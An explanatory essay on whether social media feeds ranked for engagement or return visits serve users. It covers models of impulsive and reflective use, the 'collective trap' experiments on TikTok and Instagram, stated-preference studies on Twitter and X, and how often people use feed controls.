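Even a company that put return visits above all else wouldn't necessarily serve its users well, because that depends on why they return. Platforms argue that people come back to what they value and can stay away from a feed they find worthless, so a ranking that brings more visits has presumably made the feed better. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, since it infers what people want from what they do. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked.

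Critics answer that people also open an app out of habit, impulse or fear of missing out, and may not be glad they did. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, makes a related complaint in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). He argues that people react to some posts because they agree and to others because they are angry, but platforms treat both reactions as a sign that people want more.

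Asking people has its own problems, since they may give answers that sound respectable. Several participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" got significantly different answers. A platform can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify demoting content it already wanted to demote.

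### An impulsive self and a reflective one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what a platform could learn from behavior if both sides are partly right. They compare the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would be fine if it held salad. The platform in their model means well, as the host does, so any harm comes from misreading what people do.

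In the model, a reflective self decides whether to open the app and wants to see a certain number of items. An impulsive self reacts faster. If an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one before the reflective self can object. The reflective self can leave only after an item that doesn't trigger the impulse. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
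- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

On average the user sees 1/(1 − q) items that she wanted and p/(1 − p) that she didn't, so

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

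net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

A user with v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0 sees ten items, wants all of them, and gets a net value of 20. Suppose the platform tries two new rankings that each double her session to 20 items. One shows posts that hold her interest for longer (q = 0.95), which raises her net value to 40. The other shows posts that are hard to scroll away from (p = 10/11). She still wants only ten items but sees ten more, and her net value falls to 10. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these two rankings apart.

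If the platform keeps raising p, her sessions lengthen to 30 items and her net value reaches zero. Any further increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the ranking with the longest sessions always gives the user zero net value. This could explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

Some moreishness can still leave users better off if the posts that trigger impulses are also more enjoyable. A platform therefore shouldn't aim only to eliminate unwanted viewing, since it would meet that goal if nobody opened the app. Session length can also mislead when impulse plays no part, as when a viewer watches a long series of instructional videos because the site didn't show her the one short video that would have been enough. Maximizing session length can still be a reasonable policy, for example if no content is very moreish and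 all of it has about the same value.

### What visits reveal that session length doesn't

Return visits are more informative in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to make them. Rearranging the formula for net value shows that the user opens the app when

W < v × (items wanted / items seen)

If the value of her alternatives, W, varies evenly between 0 and 4 from day to day, she visits under the original ranking when W is below 3, or on 75 percent of days. With the more interesting posts she still visits on 75 percent of days. With the moreish ones the limit drops to 3 × 10/20 = 1.5, and she visits on only 37.5 percent of days. A team that judged the moreish ranking by session length would launch it, and would learn that her active days had halved only by counting them. Total viewing would not reveal the drop, because she watches an average of 7.5 items per day under both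 the original and the moreish ranking.

This is a good argument for using retention as a goal, but it assumes that the reflective self makes every decision to visit and knows what to expect. A woman who unlocks her phone to check the time and ends up on Instagram hasn't weighed whether to visit. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment on digital addiction, people mostly ignored how today's use would affect later use. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that videos embedded in other sites also reach people who never chose to visit the platform.

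They suggest two other ways to detect moreishness. A platform can survey people after sessions of different lengths, and if satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. It can also suggest a break, which people who still want more will dismiss, while those who were watching only on impulse will tend to leave. Meta will have such data on teenagers once its legal settlement requires it to prompt them every 15 minutes.

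### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

A platform can also gain visits because staying away has become less attractive. If all of Ana's friends discuss what they saw on TikTok, an evening without it is worth less to her. The model then predicts that she will open the app more often, even if the videos are no better.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this effect with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks, and the answers could determine real payments. Then they asked students to answer again, assuming that the other participating students at their university had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked about deactivating everyone's account at once, including the student's own, which they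 said would happen if two-thirds of the university's students signed up.

| Active users' average answers, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if others are also paid to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Since 92 percent of TikTok users wanted money to leave on their own and 60 percent would pay for everyone to leave, at least 52 percent must have given both answers. The average user lost $24 from the app's existence, but would have lost $24 + $55 = $79 as the only person without it. Using TikTok was therefore sensible even for someone with perfect self-control.

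Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps, and students placed a positive value on the apps' existence, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the result. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked students why they used something they wished didn't exist. Students most often mentioned the fear of missing out, while others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

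The dollar amounts may not hold for other people. Only 57 percent of people who started the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and people who would like to quit may be more likely to agree. The average for Instagram is also close to zero, and most of its users would not have paid.

The experiment concerned the existence of the apps, not the order of their feeds, so a chronological Instagram could trap people in the same way. In an A/B test of two rankings, members of both groups have friends on the app, so the fear of missing out doesn't easily explain why one ranking brings back more people. It could if that ranking increases the fear, for instance by showing people more photos of parties they weren't invited to.

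### Stated preferences on Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with what its users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that each person's ranked feed would have shown, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

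The ranked tweets scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones (p = 0.022). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would score higher than a random chronological one about 52 percent of the time. Among political tweets, the ranked ones scored 0.18 standard deviations lower (p = 0.005), and a random ranked tweet would do so only about 45 percent of the time.

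Twitter's ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and these tweets left readers feeling worse about those opponents. The ranked tweets made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted the increase in happiness but expected the other three emotions to decrease, because platforms choose rankings that bring people back.

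The tiny overall advantage is compatible with the platforms' position. A small rise in the chance that someone continues after each item can lengthen a session considerably, so slightly better tweets might keep people reading for much longer. The results for political tweets are harder to reconcile with that position, because people preferred the political tweets they would have seen without ranking.

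The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisanship than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same, so the feed mostly reduced attacks on the reader's own side. Favoring non-hostile tweets when ratings were tied removed much of this imbalance. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so the experiment can't show what a platform could achieve with thousands.

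### Stated values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X promotes the values its users hold. The 715 American participants filled in a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A language model then labeled the values expressed in posts from the participants' "Following" and "For You" feeds. The researchers used this data to estimate which values made a post by a followed account more likely to reach "For You".

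The table compares the order in which people ranked the 19 values with the order in other data. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| What X's ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
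| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but X's ranking of those accounts' posts leaned against those values, averaging −0.150. In a second, preregistered study, the figure was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037).

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. Democrats in particular may reply to posts they object to, and the ranking, which gave predicted replies far more weight than likes, may then have shown them more such posts. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The data on participants' own behavior cover 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8 percent of those actions were replies, the argument rests on about 65 replies. The researchers call for a causal test.

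Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. X's ranking tended to amplify posts about conformity, security and tradition and hold back posts about caring. Many people would say that caring matters more to them than tradition, so this general tilt could produce a negative correlation even if the system had learned nothing from users' arguments. People's values are also an imperfect guide to what they want in their feeds, since someone who cares little for tradition may still want to read about it. X has since replaced the 2024 system and now gives replies less weight relative to likes.

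### Controls that few people use

Most platforms already let people correct the feed themselves. But apart from choosing whom to follow, at most a few percent of users use the controls over ranking, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An internal Meta document from 2021 shows how much the default matters. Only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35 percent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default and let people restore them.

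If the two groups were similar, about 65 people in 100 wanted the counts enough to turn them on, fewer than one wanted them gone enough to turn them off, and the other 34 kept whichever setting they were given. So the low figure doesn't prove that people liked the counts, nor does the high one prove that a third of them disliked the counts. Twitter's 2022 estimate that between 1 and 10 percent of users had opted out of its ranked feed needs the same caution. A year later, 24 percent of Gauthier and colleagues' sample of X users were using the chronological tab, though people who volunteer for a study of feeds may not be typical.

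One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making controls more prominent, with methods such as prompting people and placing the control on every item. Even rare clicks can improve the feed for everyone if a platform trains a model on them. In 2022 Facebook used signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3 percent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent.

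Instagram's newest control, Your Algorithm, gives people a list of topics inferred from their activity and lets them edit it. Instagram began testing it on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Correcting a list is less work than writing one, so more people may use this control than use older settings, but Instagram's announcement included no figures on use or return visits. Topics are also a crude way to describe what someone wants, since a person may like politics but dislike the shouting that comes with it.

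### Ranking by what people say they want

The largest public experiment on this question tested single articles. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they would actually want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models on the answers and used them to recommend one article to each new participant. For 2,504 people the "actual" and "ideal" models chose different articles, with these results (the last three rows are on a seven-point scale):

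| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but said they were slightly more inclined to come back for another (p = 0.028). They may have overstated their intention to use a worthy service, just as people overstate their interest in worthy articles. The experiment also had everyone read the recommended article before answering. On a real site, the 60 percent who didn't choose the "ideal" article would have missed its benefits.

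*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let people set how much weight their feed gives to each value in Epstein's questionnaire. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed greatly from engagement-ranked ones. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds like these could become echo chambers, which he called "very scary and dark", but he guessed that many people would ask for some variety.

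The best public evidence that a feed can follow stated preferences and keep its users comes from Meta's tests. Meta trained one ranking on whether people expected to return for similar videos, and it slightly raised sessions and reduced complaints. Facebook's weaker demotion of posts that users would call "bad for the world" did not reduce sessions. So a platform can act on some survey answers without losing visits. But neither survey asked people what they wanted to see, and neither published result covers both return visits and people's opinion of the new feed over several months. No platform has published such a result for user controls.

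Direct measures of well-being have not settled whether a feed that retains people serves them. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to assess its switch to ranking by meaningful social interactions. It found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. An effect that small could still matter across a billion people, but most experiments would not detect it.

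WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a study by Meta employees and researchers from several universities. Facebook changes its ranking for volunteers so that their feeds respond to their feedback over several months. The group does not appear to have published its results.
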